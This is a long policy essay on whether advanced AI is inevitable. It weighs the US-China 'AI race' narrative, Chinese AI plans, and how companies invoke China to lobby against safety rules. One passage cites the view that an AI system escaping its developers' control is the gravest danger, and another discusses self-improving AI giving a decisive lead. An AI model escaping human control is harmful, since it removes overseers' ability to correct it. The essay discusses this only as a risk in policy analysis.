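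In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom made a more careful claim about the long run, which he called the technological completion conjecture. It holds that humanity will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide, as long as scientific and technological development does not effectively cease. The conjecture implies that a ban on AI alone would eventually fail, because other research would continue. But it does not specify when a capability will be obtained, who will build it, or in what form. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) quotes the conjecture and notes that Bostrom apparently rejects the conclusion scientists often draw from such reasoning, that blocking a dangerous line of research is futile.

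### Technologies that people slowed or gave up

Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, lists technologies that people have slowed or forgone because of worries about safety or ethics, including nuclear power, genetically modified food, geoengineering, human cloning and human gene editing. American regulators also banned human trials of vaccines against strep A bacteria from the 1970s to the 2000s, even though the infection killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Countries have also arrived at similar restrictions without a treaty. Hardly anyone pursues human cloning, though Grace thinks it would make a country more competitive, and China imprisoned a scientist who had edited the genes of babies.

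Barnett and colleagues reply that technologies such as nuclear power and cloning offered too little. People who give up nuclear power can burn coal or gas. Cloning would take decades, if not centuries, to give anyone a real advantage, and people have had only about one generation to try it. They think nuclear weapons are a better test, because nothing else does the same job and many countries built them despite international efforts to control them.

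They have a point, because nothing on Grace's list clearly both offered a quick, overwhelming advantage and lacked a substitute. A strep vaccine saves lives but doesn't help one country defeat another, and Grace concedes that some of the weapons may not have been very useful.

But their own examples are weaker evidence than they seem. Britain failed to keep its designs for industrial machinery at home in the early nineteenth century, and the United States failed to contain strong encryption in the 1990s. In both cases, others copied something that already existed. These cases are relevant to AI models that anyone can download, but less relevant to whether anyone has to build the first superhuman system. Nuclear weapons exist, as a determinist would expect, but most countries do not have them, and Grace counts non-proliferation among the world's more impressive feats of coordination.

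Drago also complains that Barnett and colleagues change their claim. They first say that inventions follow almost automatically once conditions allow, but later say this only of inventions with overwhelming advantages. Whenever people forgo a technology, one can then say that its advantage must have been too small. A fair test would rank technologies by expected advantage first, then check which ones people had built. Nobody has run such a test, and the historical record probably underrepresents technologies that people chose not to build, because a project that a committee declined to fund leaves few traces.

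Technologies can also arrive late even when nobody opposes them. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but according to Grace nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939. Bacterial illnesses killed about 300,000 Americans in 1930. Technical difficulties may explain part of the 11-year lag, but Grace takes it as a sign that economic forces are weaker than people suppose.

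Barnett and colleagues accept that people may be able to delay or regulate a technology, and Grace thinks humanity probably won't avoid artificial general intelligence forever. So they largely agree that it will come eventually, but disagree about the value of a delay. Grace argues that even a couple of years would allow more safety research and give public opinion and relations between governments time to change. She suspects that people who discuss AI tend to treat any delay short of forever as no delay at all. Barnett and colleagues think delay would do great harm, since they expect AI to bring cures that could lengthen billions of lives. The dispute is about how good or dangerous AI will be, so calling AI inevitable doesn't settle it.

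### A law that engineers planned to keep

Steady trends are among the best evidence that technology has a course of its own, and Dafoe's example is Moore's law. In 1965 the engineer Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, observed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year and predicted that this would continue for ten more years. In 1975 he changed the doubling period to two years, and the industry roughly kept to that pace for decades. Dafoe calls the trend astounding because people could predict transistor density years in advance.

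Chip makers kept to the two-year interval partly because they planned to. Nothing in physics requires it, and Moore himself came to describe his law as more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy. A new generation of chips needs new optics, chemicals, machines and design software, which come from different companies, and a supplier gains little by being ready long before the others. From the early 1990s the American industry published shared roadmaps of what each kind of supplier would have to achieve and by when. Each company could then invest on the assumption that the rest would keep to the schedule, as in a stag hunt. Industry associations in Europe, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan later joined in, and the series continued until 2016.

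The roadmaps show that companies coordinated around the forecast, but not how much slower progress would have been without it. The trend was already over twenty-five years old when the first roadmap appeared, and competition may explain most of that earlier progress. The improvements also had to be physically possible, since no roadmap could have doubled the speed of airliners every two years. The engineers who wrote the roadmaps knew they were setting targets, so by Biggs's test the law is partly a convention rather than a self-fulfilling prophecy.

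Dafoe sees the scaling laws of AI as a successor to Moore's law. They relate a model's performance to its size and to the data and computing power used in training. These laws can help a company estimate how a model ten times larger would perform, but not whether investors will pay for one.

### Who can change the path?

Even people who accept much of determinism may care a great deal about how a technology arrives. *Water Above the Ocean*, an essay by a self-described technodeterminist, compares AI with the break-up of the British Empire. Britain was bound to lose America, Canada, Australia and India eventually. Canada and Australia separated slowly and peacefully, but India's independence displaced millions of people and left hundreds of thousands dead.

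Small groups have already affected the path of AI, though estimates of how much are guesses. Drago cites Google's decision to publish the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and the billion dollars that donors pledged to OpenAI when it was a non-profit. He also cites the release of ChatGPT, which most people at OpenAI did not expect to succeed. He believes such choices brought general intelligence decades closer. Researchers worried about safety also helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Dafoe gives a more modest estimate of their effect, suggesting that without any investment in AI safety, the market might have produced such techniques perhaps two years later.

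The form AI takes may be easier to influence than its arrival. Barnett and colleagues expect autonomous agents to outcompete human workers with tools because agents scale better. A person with a vacuum cleaner can clean only the room they are in, whereas a factory could turn out a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms. Drago wants investors to support AI that helps people work, just as governments subsidised renewable energy for years before it could compete with coal and oil. He admits that he cannot guarantee success. Dafoe explains that such steering is hard because someone has to find two workable paths and then predict which will turn out better.

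Still, the economic incentives that Barnett and colleagues describe can change. Whether a robot is cheaper than a cleaner depends on wages, taxes and who pays when the robot breaks something, and legislatures can change the last two. Heilbroner similarly observed that few people buy labour-saving machines where labour is cheap.

The comparison of humanity to a stream also assumes that people will never get better at deciding things together. Unlike water, people can set up parliaments and inspectorates, and AI might itself help them negotiate agreements and check that others keep them. Humanity might need centuries to become that well organised, while advanced AI may take only decades, but the outcome would then depend on which comes first, so delaying AI would help.

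### What remains of the claim

It is plausible that advanced AI will eventually arrive if civilisation survives and research continues. But this claim would be just as true if AI arrived in 2400, so it gives a government little guidance about the next decade.

The claim that advanced AI will arrive soon is a forecast, and perhaps a good one. It depends on investors continuing to pay for data centres, chip makers continuing to supply them, and governments allowing both. Any of these could change, so the arrival of advanced AI within twenty years may be likely without being inevitable. The claim that it must take the form of agents that replace workers is weaker, because it also depends on tax, labour and liability law leaving replacement the cheaper option.

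The claim that AI will come whatever any one actor does is true of most actors. Suppose that five companies are trying to build it and that each, independently, has a 60% chance of succeeding within ten years. The chance that at least one succeeds is 99%. If one company gives up, the chance falls only to 97%, so its managers can accurately say that leaving would hardly change whether AI is built. But leaving would affect the timing. If the five are equally good and would together take ten years on average, with a constant chance of success each year, four would take twelve and a half, assuming the fifth company's staff do not join the others. An actor that controlled something the rest needed, such as the supply of advanced chips, could have a far greater effect.

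Now suppose an agreement cuts each company's chance to 10%. The chance that at least one succeeds within ten years falls to 41%. So the five companies may be able to stop AI together even if no single company can. A joint pause would have to be tight, though, since even this agreement leaves a large risk. But if all five reason that their own restraint would make no difference, all five continue, and the chance stays at 99%. Each is right about the effect of its own restraint, but together they could probably have delayed the outcome. In Washington, people who think such an agreement is impossible usually argue that China would build advanced AI anyway.

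## Does talk of an AI race with China describe a race or create one?

The White House titled its AI Action Plan of July 2025 "Winning the Race" and opened it by declaring that the United States was in "a race to achieve global dominance". As *Foreign Affairs* objected in *The Myth of the AI Race*, the government was treating AI as a contest with "a single finish line and a single victor". Someone who talks of a race with China may be making any of three claims:

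- The two countries compete over AI.
- The competition has a finish line, and whoever crosses it first wins a lasting prize.
- Restraint by one country is futile, because the other would keep going and win.

Hardly anyone disputes that the United States and China compete. Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, questions much of Washington's thinking but accepts that "the competition with China is real". But a competition doesn't need a finish line. Car makers have competed for over a century without any of them winning, and for much of that time they have followed safety rules. Even if there is a finish line, restraint isn't necessarily futile, because the rival might hold back too or be too far behind to take advantage.

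American officials have disagreed about what winning means. Several senior Biden administration officials came to believe that AGI might arrive soon and suddenly, and that whoever had it first would dominate permanently, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI.

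Some of Donald Trump's advisers see the race differently. Sriram Krishnan called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction", and David Sacks said that winning meant that "the world runs on the American technology stack". That is a contest for market share, which a company can lose one year and win back the next. Yet when Vice President JD Vance argued against a pause for safety, he warned that Americans could end up "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I.", which assumes that one side can win for good. So officials who disagree about what winning means can still use the word "race" to argue against slowing down.

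### A "dangerous fiction"

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) gave an early warning about describing AI development as a race. They worried that both this rhetoric and an actual race could lead developers to cut corners on safety and governance, and could make conflict more likely. They thought the rhetoric had some basis, because research groups were competing for a small pool of talented people and China had announced that it wanted to lead the world in AI. They also looked for other ways to describe the rush that might encourage collaboration.

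CNAS's *Killer Apps* (2019) argued that viewing AI development as an arms race misjudges the dangers of AI and adds new ones. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019), a review of ethical guidelines, repeated the earlier warning about the race narrative but concluded that in practice a race had "long since established itself".

In a 2026 chapter that Rendall and colleagues quote, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, now a professor at Cambridge, makes the bolder claim that the story of China racing to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Elsewhere he calls it a "dangerous fiction", dangerous partly because it could become a self-fulfilling prophecy.

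When Ó hÉigeartaigh calls the race a fiction, he denies only that China is trying to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI) first. He accepts that competition and rivalry between the United States and China are inevitable for now in *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are*, an article he and the independent researcher Kristy Loke published in The Wire China. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) includes the same argument, that a race needs at least two competitors trying to win, and that the only real race to AGI is among companies based mostly in the United States.

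If that is right, the race claim closely fits Merton's definition. The belief that China is racing would be false at first and would come true if American preparations persuaded China to start. Whether the belief is false now depends on what China is trying to do.

### What is China trying to do?

In 2017 China's State Council published a New Generation AI Development Plan, which aimed to make China the world leader in AI by 2030. Transformer dates American fears of losing a race from that year. The plan is good evidence that China wanted to compete, but weaker evidence of a race to AGI, because a country can lead the world in AI by selling more of it or using it better.

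Later plans focus mostly on using AI. The AI+ Initiative, which Transformer describes as China's most comprehensive blueprint for AI, does not mention AGI or superintelligence. Its aim is to spread AI across industries, mainly to strengthen the economy and deal with demographic problems. The 15th Five-Year Plan, published in March 2026, does promise to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", but Transformer takes the cautious wording as a sign that Beijing has not committed to any approach. The Chinese term for AGI is also closer to "general-purpose artificial intelligence", so the promise may cover less than an American reader would assume.

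China's conduct fits these documents fairly well. A state project to build AGI on the American model would need enormous computing power in one place, and Transformer found no concerted government move to centralise it. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke report that most of China's influential policy advisers doubt that AGI is imminent and think current methods probably won't be enough to reach it. They also report that a 2024 party resolution proposed an AI security oversight system, and that in February 2025 Chinese experts launched, with government support, a counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. But a government can support a safety institute and still race, so the lack of a central computing project is better evidence.

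Chinese companies are more ambitious than the plans. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. Transformer replies that they invest a fraction of what Western companies do. Zhipu raised about $2 billion from its funding rounds and stock-market listing, whereas Microsoft alone put $13 billion into OpenAI. But Zhipu is just one start-up, and Alibaba can pay for research from its own profits. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* also cites a Bank of China announcement of 1 trillion yuan (roughly $140 billion) in investment.

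Chinese companies may be spending little because they can't buy what they want. At a debate covered by IT Brief New Zealand, Lindsay Gorman of the German Marshall Fund quoted the head of DeepSeek as saying that money had "never been the problem", and that bans on advanced chips were. DeepSeek might spend much more if it could buy those chips.

Some Chinese scientists also believe that general intelligence needs a body that can act in the physical world. They include Zhu Songchun, who leads the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award. An American who counted only data centres could miss a Chinese effort to build AGI through robotics.

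Some signs point the other way. Reuters reported that China had told leading AI figures to avoid travelling to the United States over security concerns, and NBC News reported in October 2025 that people in China were starting to talk about superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues, writing a year later, cite the NBC report but still find that China is not obviously talking or behaving as if it wants to reach superintelligence first, "at any rate in public". They add that neither country has imposed the secrecy of the nuclear arms race.

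These accounts are less independent than they look. The Transformer article is based on a study its author wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh, and Rendall and colleagues also rely on Ó hÉigeartaigh. Still, nobody on the other side has produced evidence of a Chinese state project to reach AGI first. Most likely, China competes hard and several of its companies want AGI, but its government has not organised a rush to build it.

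Governments can change their minds quickly, so a claim that China is racing could be false today and true two years from now, with or without American encouragement. Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted in 2024 that the Chinese Communist Party would "wake up" to AGI.

### Is there a finish line?

Arbel and Tokson (2026), two American law professors, argue in *The AI Race Isn’t Real* that no one can win. They point out that the space race had an obvious end, when astronauts planted a flag on the Moon. Military AI has no such end, because each side keeps adding dangerous capabilities. To make a lead permanent, the leader would have to conquer its rival, destroy its ability to do AI research, or threaten it into lasting submission. They say that officials who want this should argue for it openly instead of describing it as winning a race.

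They also argue that knowledge leaks, so a leader that speeds up also speeds up its followers. Google published the design of the transformer in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. Anthropic says that three Chinese companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to put more than 16 million questions to its models, then trained their own models on the answers, a practice known as distillation.

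A company can give knowledge away without publishing it. OpenAI said little about its methods when it released o1 in September 2024, but the release showed competitors that models could do much better if they spent more computing power working through a problem before answering. DeepSeek released a model of the same kind, R1, four months later. It may already have been working on one, so the four months don't show how much time o1 saved it.

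Some technologies leak much less. Arbel and Tokson acknowledge that leads in stealth aircraft and in the machines that print the finest patterns on chips have lasted for decades, because they depend on factories, capital and skills that nobody can copy from a paper. Whether AI resembles those technologies depends on how much computing power matters. In an interview for ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, Chris McGuire called total computing power the key factor. Arbel and Tokson think that o1 moved the contest towards better algorithms, where Chinese companies can innovate. But o1 also uses more chips because it works longer on each question, so it may have made computing power more valuable too.

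The argument that an AI race has a finish line is strongest if AI can improve itself. An article for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that the first country to build AGI would keep its monopoly almost permanently, so each government would rather launch an unsafe system than let the other go first. Another Lowy Institute article quotes the writer Dan Wang, who expects Chinese companies to follow closely behind an American superintelligence. He thinks the United States would lose its monopoly, as it did with the atomic bomb, unless superintelligence gave it a decisive advantage immediately.

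Arbel and Tokson answer that a lead would last only if self-improvement brought exponential growth. Otherwise, they say, rivals would catch up soon after their own systems began improving themselves. They expect shortages of hardware and electricity to slow the process, and note that returns normally diminish as a technology develops.

Some invented numbers show what this disagreement turns on. The Institute for Security Studies, in *Why AI rivalry may actually make the world safer*, puts the gap between American and Chinese AI in 2026 at seven months, or 2.7% in performance. It names no source for either figure, and the percentage means little without knowing the test. But take the seven months as given:

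- If capability doubles every year, the leader's systems are about 50% more capable than the follower's.
- If AI starts improving itself at some level and capability then doubles every month, the leader is 128 times as capable by the time the follower reaches that level.
- If each doubling takes twice as long as the last (one month, then two, then four), the leader is eight times as capable when the follower reaches that level, but less than twice as capable eight months later.

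The leader is seven months ahead in every case. With diminishing returns, its advantage shrinks, as Arbel and Tokson expect, but stays large for a few months. A government might use those months to disable its rival, the only lasting victory they think possible. It might also find that an eightfold or even a 128-fold advantage in software is not enough to locate submarines or build factories. And if the follower steals the leader's model, the gap closes no matter how fast AI improves.

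There is no proof of a finish line, but nobody can rule out a short period in which a small lead could become decisive, and that is enough to worry a defence ministry. Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Whether he is right depends on the size of both risks, and a country can judge the risk of falling behind much more confidently once it has checked whether its rival is trying to get ahead.

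### Would holding back be futile?

Restraint by one side is not necessarily pointless, even if the prize for winning is real. Countries may race even when racing doesn't best serve their own interests, and AI Impacts argues that giving up on coordination is justified only if it does. In the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, Graylin called the belief that China wouldn't slow down if America did "complete BS". He may be right, but a lot depends on how Chinese companies are keeping up.

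Suppose American companies advance by 12 units a year, and Chinese companies could advance by only 4 through their own research but keep pace by copying. If the Americans slow to 6, the Chinese can catch up but can't pull ahead, because they will have nothing left to copy. They take the lead only if the Americans drop below 4. In this example the United States loses its lead by slowing down, but the pace of AI halves in both countries, so the slowdown isn't futile. If the Chinese companies could advance by 12 on their own, the same slowdown would put them ahead.

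The argument that knowledge leaks from leader to follower therefore supports unilateral restraint only if the follower depends heavily on the leader. Nobody has measured how fast Chinese companies would advance on their own. They clearly do some original work, since Meta reportedly set up teams of engineers to work out how DeepSeek had built R1.

Aschenbrenner wants the United States to compete fiercely, but he has his own reason to reject the claim that restraint is always futile. He argued that if the country had a healthy lead, it could "cash in" part of that lead for work on safety. On that view, a two-month American pause would be acceptable with a two-year lead but risky with a seven-month lead. Gorman and the former congressman Will Hurd defend chip controls by arguing that they give the United States a real advantage.

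Rendall and colleagues doubt that the United States would use such a lead as Aschenbrenner hopes. China might attack before the United States reached superintelligence, and an American monopoly could help a would-be dictator at home. They also see little sign that the Trump administration would use a lead to work on safety.

### Could rivalry make AI safer?

The Institute for Security Studies, an African think tank, welcomes the narrow gap. It argues that neither superpower will accept global rules for AI unless the two are roughly equal. It compares AI to nuclear weapons, which the United States used only while no other country had them. Once the Soviet Union had caught up, fear of mutual destruction kept the peace, and the two sides later negotiated treaties and inspections.

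The Soviet Union had far fewer warheads than the United States during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, so parity wasn't what restrained the two governments. Deterrence also works on a rival who fears retaliation, but it does nothing to stop a country's own AI from escaping its control, which Rendall and colleagues consider the worst danger.

The political scientist Sarah Kreps defends speed on other grounds. In her essay in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), she argues that developing AGI faster could make relations between the great powers more stable. Rendall and colleagues grant that AGI might help countries monitor arms agreements and avoid miscalculation, but only if it worked as intended.

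Those who hope that rivalry will bring safety disagree about how close the race should be. Aschenbrenner wants a large American lead, so that the leader has time to be careful, while the Institute for Security Studies wants neither side to lead, so that both will negotiate. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, the leader skips the most safety precautions when the race is close. A close race may therefore make an agreement easier to reach but the years before it more dangerous.

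Rivals can cooperate on safety without being equal. Rendall and colleagues recall that during the Cold War the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. It did so because an accidental launch would have harmed both countries. An American company that learned how to keep a superintelligent system under control would have the same reason to tell a Chinese one how to do it.

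### From Washington to Beijing and back

Arbel and Tokson call the race metaphor a possible "hyperstition", in effect a self-fulfilling prophecy. They think it draws the two countries into a security dilemma, a loop in which each round of investment prompts the next. But their essay gives no example of a Chinese decision that American talk of a race brought about. For the loop to work as they describe, four things have to happen:

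1. American officials act on a belief that China is racing.
2. People in China see those actions, or hear the talk, as hostile.
3. China pursues advanced AI harder than it otherwise would have.
4. Americans take China's response as proof that the race is real.

There is good evidence that American officials acted on the belief that they were in a race with China. In January 2025 Axios reporters described private conversations with senior Biden officials, who had calculated every move to keep China from "beating us to the AI punch". The administration had restricted China's access to advanced chips since October 2022, although it also had military reasons.

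Samm Sacks, a senior fellow at the think tank New America, was in Shanghai for the World AI Conference when the White House released its Action Plan. Sacks told Transformer that a Chinese participant at one meeting said the plan's opening line about global dominance made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This secondhand remark from one unnamed person suggests that American rhetoric weakened one side of a Chinese debate, but it doesn't show that the Chinese government changed any policy.

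Chinese commentators also complain about what the United States has done. In August 2026 the Chinese news site Guancha introduced an interview with Cai Cuihong, a scholar at Fudan University, by describing nearly a decade of American pressure on China's high-tech industries. Guancha's *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China* (2026) traces that pressure to the first Trump administration's trade restrictions on the telecoms company Huawei, and describes the current American mood as close to panic. A government that felt cornered by trade restrictions might respond the same way even if no American had ever used the word "race".

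China has reacted to such measures. When US regulators tightened restrictions on electronics-testing laboratories in mainland China and Hong Kong on 30 April 2026, Beijing protested sharply (Zhang 2026). In 2025, China summoned Nvidia to explain a capability that the firm denied its products had, and a commentary from the University of Technology Sydney expected China to push harder for self-sufficiency afterwards (UTS 2025). McGuire says that American rules have already split the production of AI chips into separate American and Chinese systems. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* calls the exchange of controls and countermeasures a "snowball effect" and warns that a cornered China may look for leverage over the United States in places such as the Taiwan Strait.

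These reactions show China trying to depend less on American technology, but not racing to AGI. That step in the loop remains an inference, and Rendall and colleagues say only that China "may feel compelled" to race if the narrative takes hold. China had set out to lead the world in AI five years before the chip controls of 2022, so it would have competed without them, though nobody knows whether it would have competed less.

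China's effect on the American debate is easier to document. Its 2017 plan alarmed American technology and defence circles, and some of their members compared the moment to the space race. In January 2025 Trump revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI safety on the day that DeepSeek released R1. Later that month Sacks, the White House adviser, said that R1 showed "the race was very competitive" and that Trump had been right to revoke the order. Trump's supporters could now cite R1 to defend a decision he had already made. In the late 1950s American experts had misjudged another rival, believing they were in what Daniel Ellsberg called a "desperate race" with the Soviet Union over missiles (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2022).

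The two governments have not always escalated. The United States has loosened its chip controls several times, for example by letting Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Rendall and colleagues take this as a sign that Washington has not consistently acted as if it were in a race either. In the spring of 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that the two countries were considering official talks on AI, and in September, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, they agreed to hold them. The Americans announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", Axios reported, while China's statement called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". China's choice of name proves little about its aims, because a government secretly racing to superintelligence might also avoid the word. But the planned talks show that two governments can compete over AI and still be willing to discuss its dangers.

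## Who gains from the claim that AI cannot be stopped?

Many of the people in Washington who say China would build advanced AI anyway also want something from the government. "Attach the word China to anything and you can get it done," Samm Sacks of New America told Transformer. Companies have used the claim about China to ask for lighter rules, military contracts, free use of copyrighted works and quicker permits for power stations.

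### What companies have asked for

Mark Zuckerberg used an early version of the argument on 10 April 2018, when senators questioned him about Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained data on some 87 million Facebook users. Senator Orrin Hatch asked him which new laws would help and which would not. Zuckerberg asked for light regulation. According to the US Senate's record, he said that companies should get special consent for sensitive features such as face recognition, but that American firms still had to be able to innovate, "or else we are going to fall behind Chinese competitors".

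Quartz's *Zuckerberg’s talking points* noted that China already had three billion-dollar companies specialising in face recognition while the United States had none, largely because the Chinese government backed its companies. Zuckerberg was right that China was strong in this field, but if state support explained most of the gap, looser American consent rules might not have closed it.

Zuckerberg had also prepared to use China against a different proposal, breaking up Facebook. Journalists photographed the notes he left on the table during a pause in the hearing. Barr reported in *Facebook’s China Argument Revealed in Zuckerberg’s Hearing Notes* that if anyone suggested a break-up, Zuckerberg planned to answer that it "strengthens Chinese companies".

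In 2024 opponents of California's Senate Bill 1047 took up the argument. The bill would have required companies to test their most powerful models for safety before releasing them. Transformer reports that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz funded a website urging Californians to lobby against the bill, saying it would "let China take the lead on AI". The legislature passed the bill anyway, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. His main stated objection was that it regulated models by size and cost and ignored how risky their uses were, so the veto doesn't show that the China argument worked.

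The American Edge Project, an advocacy group that Meta funds, ran Facebook and television advertisements about the AI race in 2025. Its chief executive, Doug Kelly, argued that a patchwork of state laws would "give China an opportunity to surge ahead". That August, Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched Leading the Future, a super PAC (a committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on American elections). It raised over $100 million to support candidates who share its "pro-AI agenda" and to oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority".

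OpenAI made the most detailed use of the argument on 13 March 2025, when it advised the White House on the coming AI Action Plan. OpenAI (2025) referred to China about 33 times, nearly always as the "PRC" or "CCP", and used it to support the company's main requests. Transformer slightly overstates this when it says that the company invoked China in every proposal, since the passages on digitising government records and training electricians don't mention the country. In the table, the first two columns summarise what OpenAI wrote, and the third adds a different policy that would answer the same worry.

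| OpenAI's request | Its reason involving China | Another answer to the same worry |
|---|---|---|
| Protect companies that join a voluntary federal scheme from state safety laws such as SB 1047 | States can enforce their laws more easily against American companies than Chinese ones | A federal safety law that also covers Chinese models sold in the United States |
| Let companies train models on copyrighted works | Chinese developers will use those works anyway | Public money to pay authors |
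| Speed up permits for power and data centres, with exemptions from environmental review | Investors will otherwise put their money into projects that the CCP backs | More officials to review applications |
| Buy AI tools for government faster | China has ambitious targets for using AI in its administration and military | Tools that the government builds itself |

Even if everything in the middle column is true, it doesn't favour the first column over the third. Those two columns differ mostly in who bears the cost. OpenAI wrote that if Chinese developers had unlimited data and American companies lost fair use (the doctrine that permits some uses of copyrighted work without the owner's consent), "the race for AI is effectively over". That is a reason to get the data to American companies, but it doesn't show that authors should pay for it rather than taxpayers or OpenAI's investors.

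The Action Plan of July 2025 gave OpenAI much of what it wanted, including fewer regulatory barriers, faster building, pressure on states not to regulate and quicker government purchasing. The company's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, had called the administration "incredibly accessible", according to Fox Business' *OpenAI lays out key proposals for Trump admin AI Action Plan*. But Google also wanted federal law to override state rules on frontier models (Abiri, 2025, *Mutually Assured Deregulation*), and in January Trump had already ordered a plan for AI dominance.

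### One claim, opposite policies

Companies that accept the race claim ask for different policies, so the claim alone doesn't settle what a country should do. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants tighter controls on chip exports, and has warned that China "could surpass us economically and militarily" if it builds powerful AI first. Nvidia, which sells the chips, calls the controls "misguided" and says that America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world".

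Each position suits the company that holds it. The controls hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors and deprive Nvidia of customers. Abiri cites a report that new restrictions in 2025 would cut Nvidia's sales by $8 billion in a single quarter. The two companies may also honestly disagree about what winning means, as officials do. Anthropic uses the argument to ask for more than controls. In its advice on the Action Plan, it urged the government to remove barriers to rapid AI deployment and warned that a shortage of energy might force American developers to move abroad.

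Military suppliers have used the claim to ask for more spending. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. Scale won a $249 million deal with the Department of Defense in 2022. The chief executive of the software company Palantir says that either "we own AI" or China and Russia will, and his company won contracts worth up to $10 billion.

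Officials wanted much the same. In 2019 the defence secretary, Mark Esper, cited China's ambitions when he asked technology companies to work with the military. In 2021 a national commission led by Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, recommended a five-fold increase in the Pentagon's AI spending. The Pentagon's AI budget request rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. AI was improving quickly in those years, so the request might have grown a good deal even without competition from China.

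In the 1980s the Reagan administration spent about a billion dollars on the Strategic Computing Initiative, partly because it feared that Japan would dominate AI. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, calls the initiative a failure even by its own standards.

Governments can also use the claim to justify doing less. AI Now argues that talk of artificial general intelligence adds a "veneer of inevitability", because if one company doesn't build it, another will. It says this gives governments an excuse to do nothing about the effects AI already has. In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, which did not become law. Supporters of the ban warned that the country would otherwise lose the race to China. In September 2026 House Speaker Mike Johnson similarly said that a moratorium on AI development would make the United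 States lose its edge over China, and that companies could regulate themselves.

Abiri, a law professor in China, finds a weaker version of the same reasoning in Beijing. In 2018 Xi Jinping told the Politburo that China must occupy "the high ground" in core AI technologies. When the government issued its rules for generative AI in July 2023, it dropped the draft's blanket licensing requirement but kept its security assessments and controls on political content. Abiri concedes that the evidence about motives is circumstantial, since outsiders cannot follow the Chinese government's internal debates.

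### Futility as a form of argument

Opponents of reform used arguments like these long before AI. In *The Rhetoric of Reaction* (1991), the economist Albert Hirschman examined two centuries of resistance to civil rights, the vote and the welfare state, and found three recurring arguments. Opponents said a reform would make the problem worse (perversity), change nothing (futility), or endanger something valuable that society had already won (jeopardy). Around 1900, for example, the Italian theorists Gaetano Mosca and Vilfredo Pareto argued that a small elite would keep ruling no matter how many people could vote.

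People who argue from futility usually appeal to a law of society that no reform can alter. Hirschman noticed that progressives had their own version, in which history was on their side and resistance to change was useless. The founders of Mechanize make this progressive version of the argument when they compare humanity to a stream running into a valley.

An inevitability claim about AI is thus a futility argument. A race claim is closer to a jeopardy argument, because people who make it accept that rules would slow American AI and fear that the country would lose its lead. Lobbyists often make both claims at once, but if rules cannot slow AI, they cannot cause the United States to lose to China. The two claims are consistent only if American law can slow American companies while nothing can slow Chinese ones, so the whole case depends on facts about China.

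An argument that follows an old pattern can still be correct. Anyone who had called Britain's ban on exporting machine designs futile would have been right. Hirschman's more useful complaint was that people call a reform futile at the first signs of trouble, before governments have had time to learn and correct their mistakes. Opponents of SB 1047 made their judgment even earlier, predicting the bill's effects on American competitiveness before it could have any. The bill never took effect, so nobody knows whether they were right.

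### Does giving up regulation buy security?

Suppose that the race is real and that winning it matters. It still might not make sense to give up regulation, and Abiri's article is an attempt to show this without disputing the race. He gives the name "Regulation Sacrifice" to the policy of putting off safety rules until a country has secured its lead, or "win first, tidy up later". The policy makes sense only if three things are true:

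1. A country can turn a burst of extra speed into a lasting lead.
2. Safety rules slow development enough to matter.
3. The security that comes from leading outweighs the dangers of lightly regulated AI.

Abiri disputes the first by citing a public leaderboard that ranks models by users' preferences. The best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025, even though the United States had about ten times as much computing power for AI and its companies attracted $109 billion of private investment in 2024, against China's $9.3 billion. Users' preferences are a poor measure of military power, but the trend makes a lasting lead look doubtful. It does less to reassure anyone who fears falling behind, because a leader that slows down might lose its lead within months if rivals can close a gap that quickly.

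On the second point, Abiri argues that clear rules can speed companies up by reducing uncertainty about who is liable for harm. Much of the research on whether rules hurt innovation concerns environmental regulation, where a review he cites found generally small effects on competitiveness. AI may differ, and a lot depends on the kind of rule, which lobbyists who say that "regulation" will lose the race rarely specify. Suppose a law requires two months of testing before each release. If a company can develop its next model during the tests, a seven-month lead shrinks once, to five months. If a law instead slowed development by a sixth, the company would lose two months of progress every year, and the lead would be gone in three and a half years.

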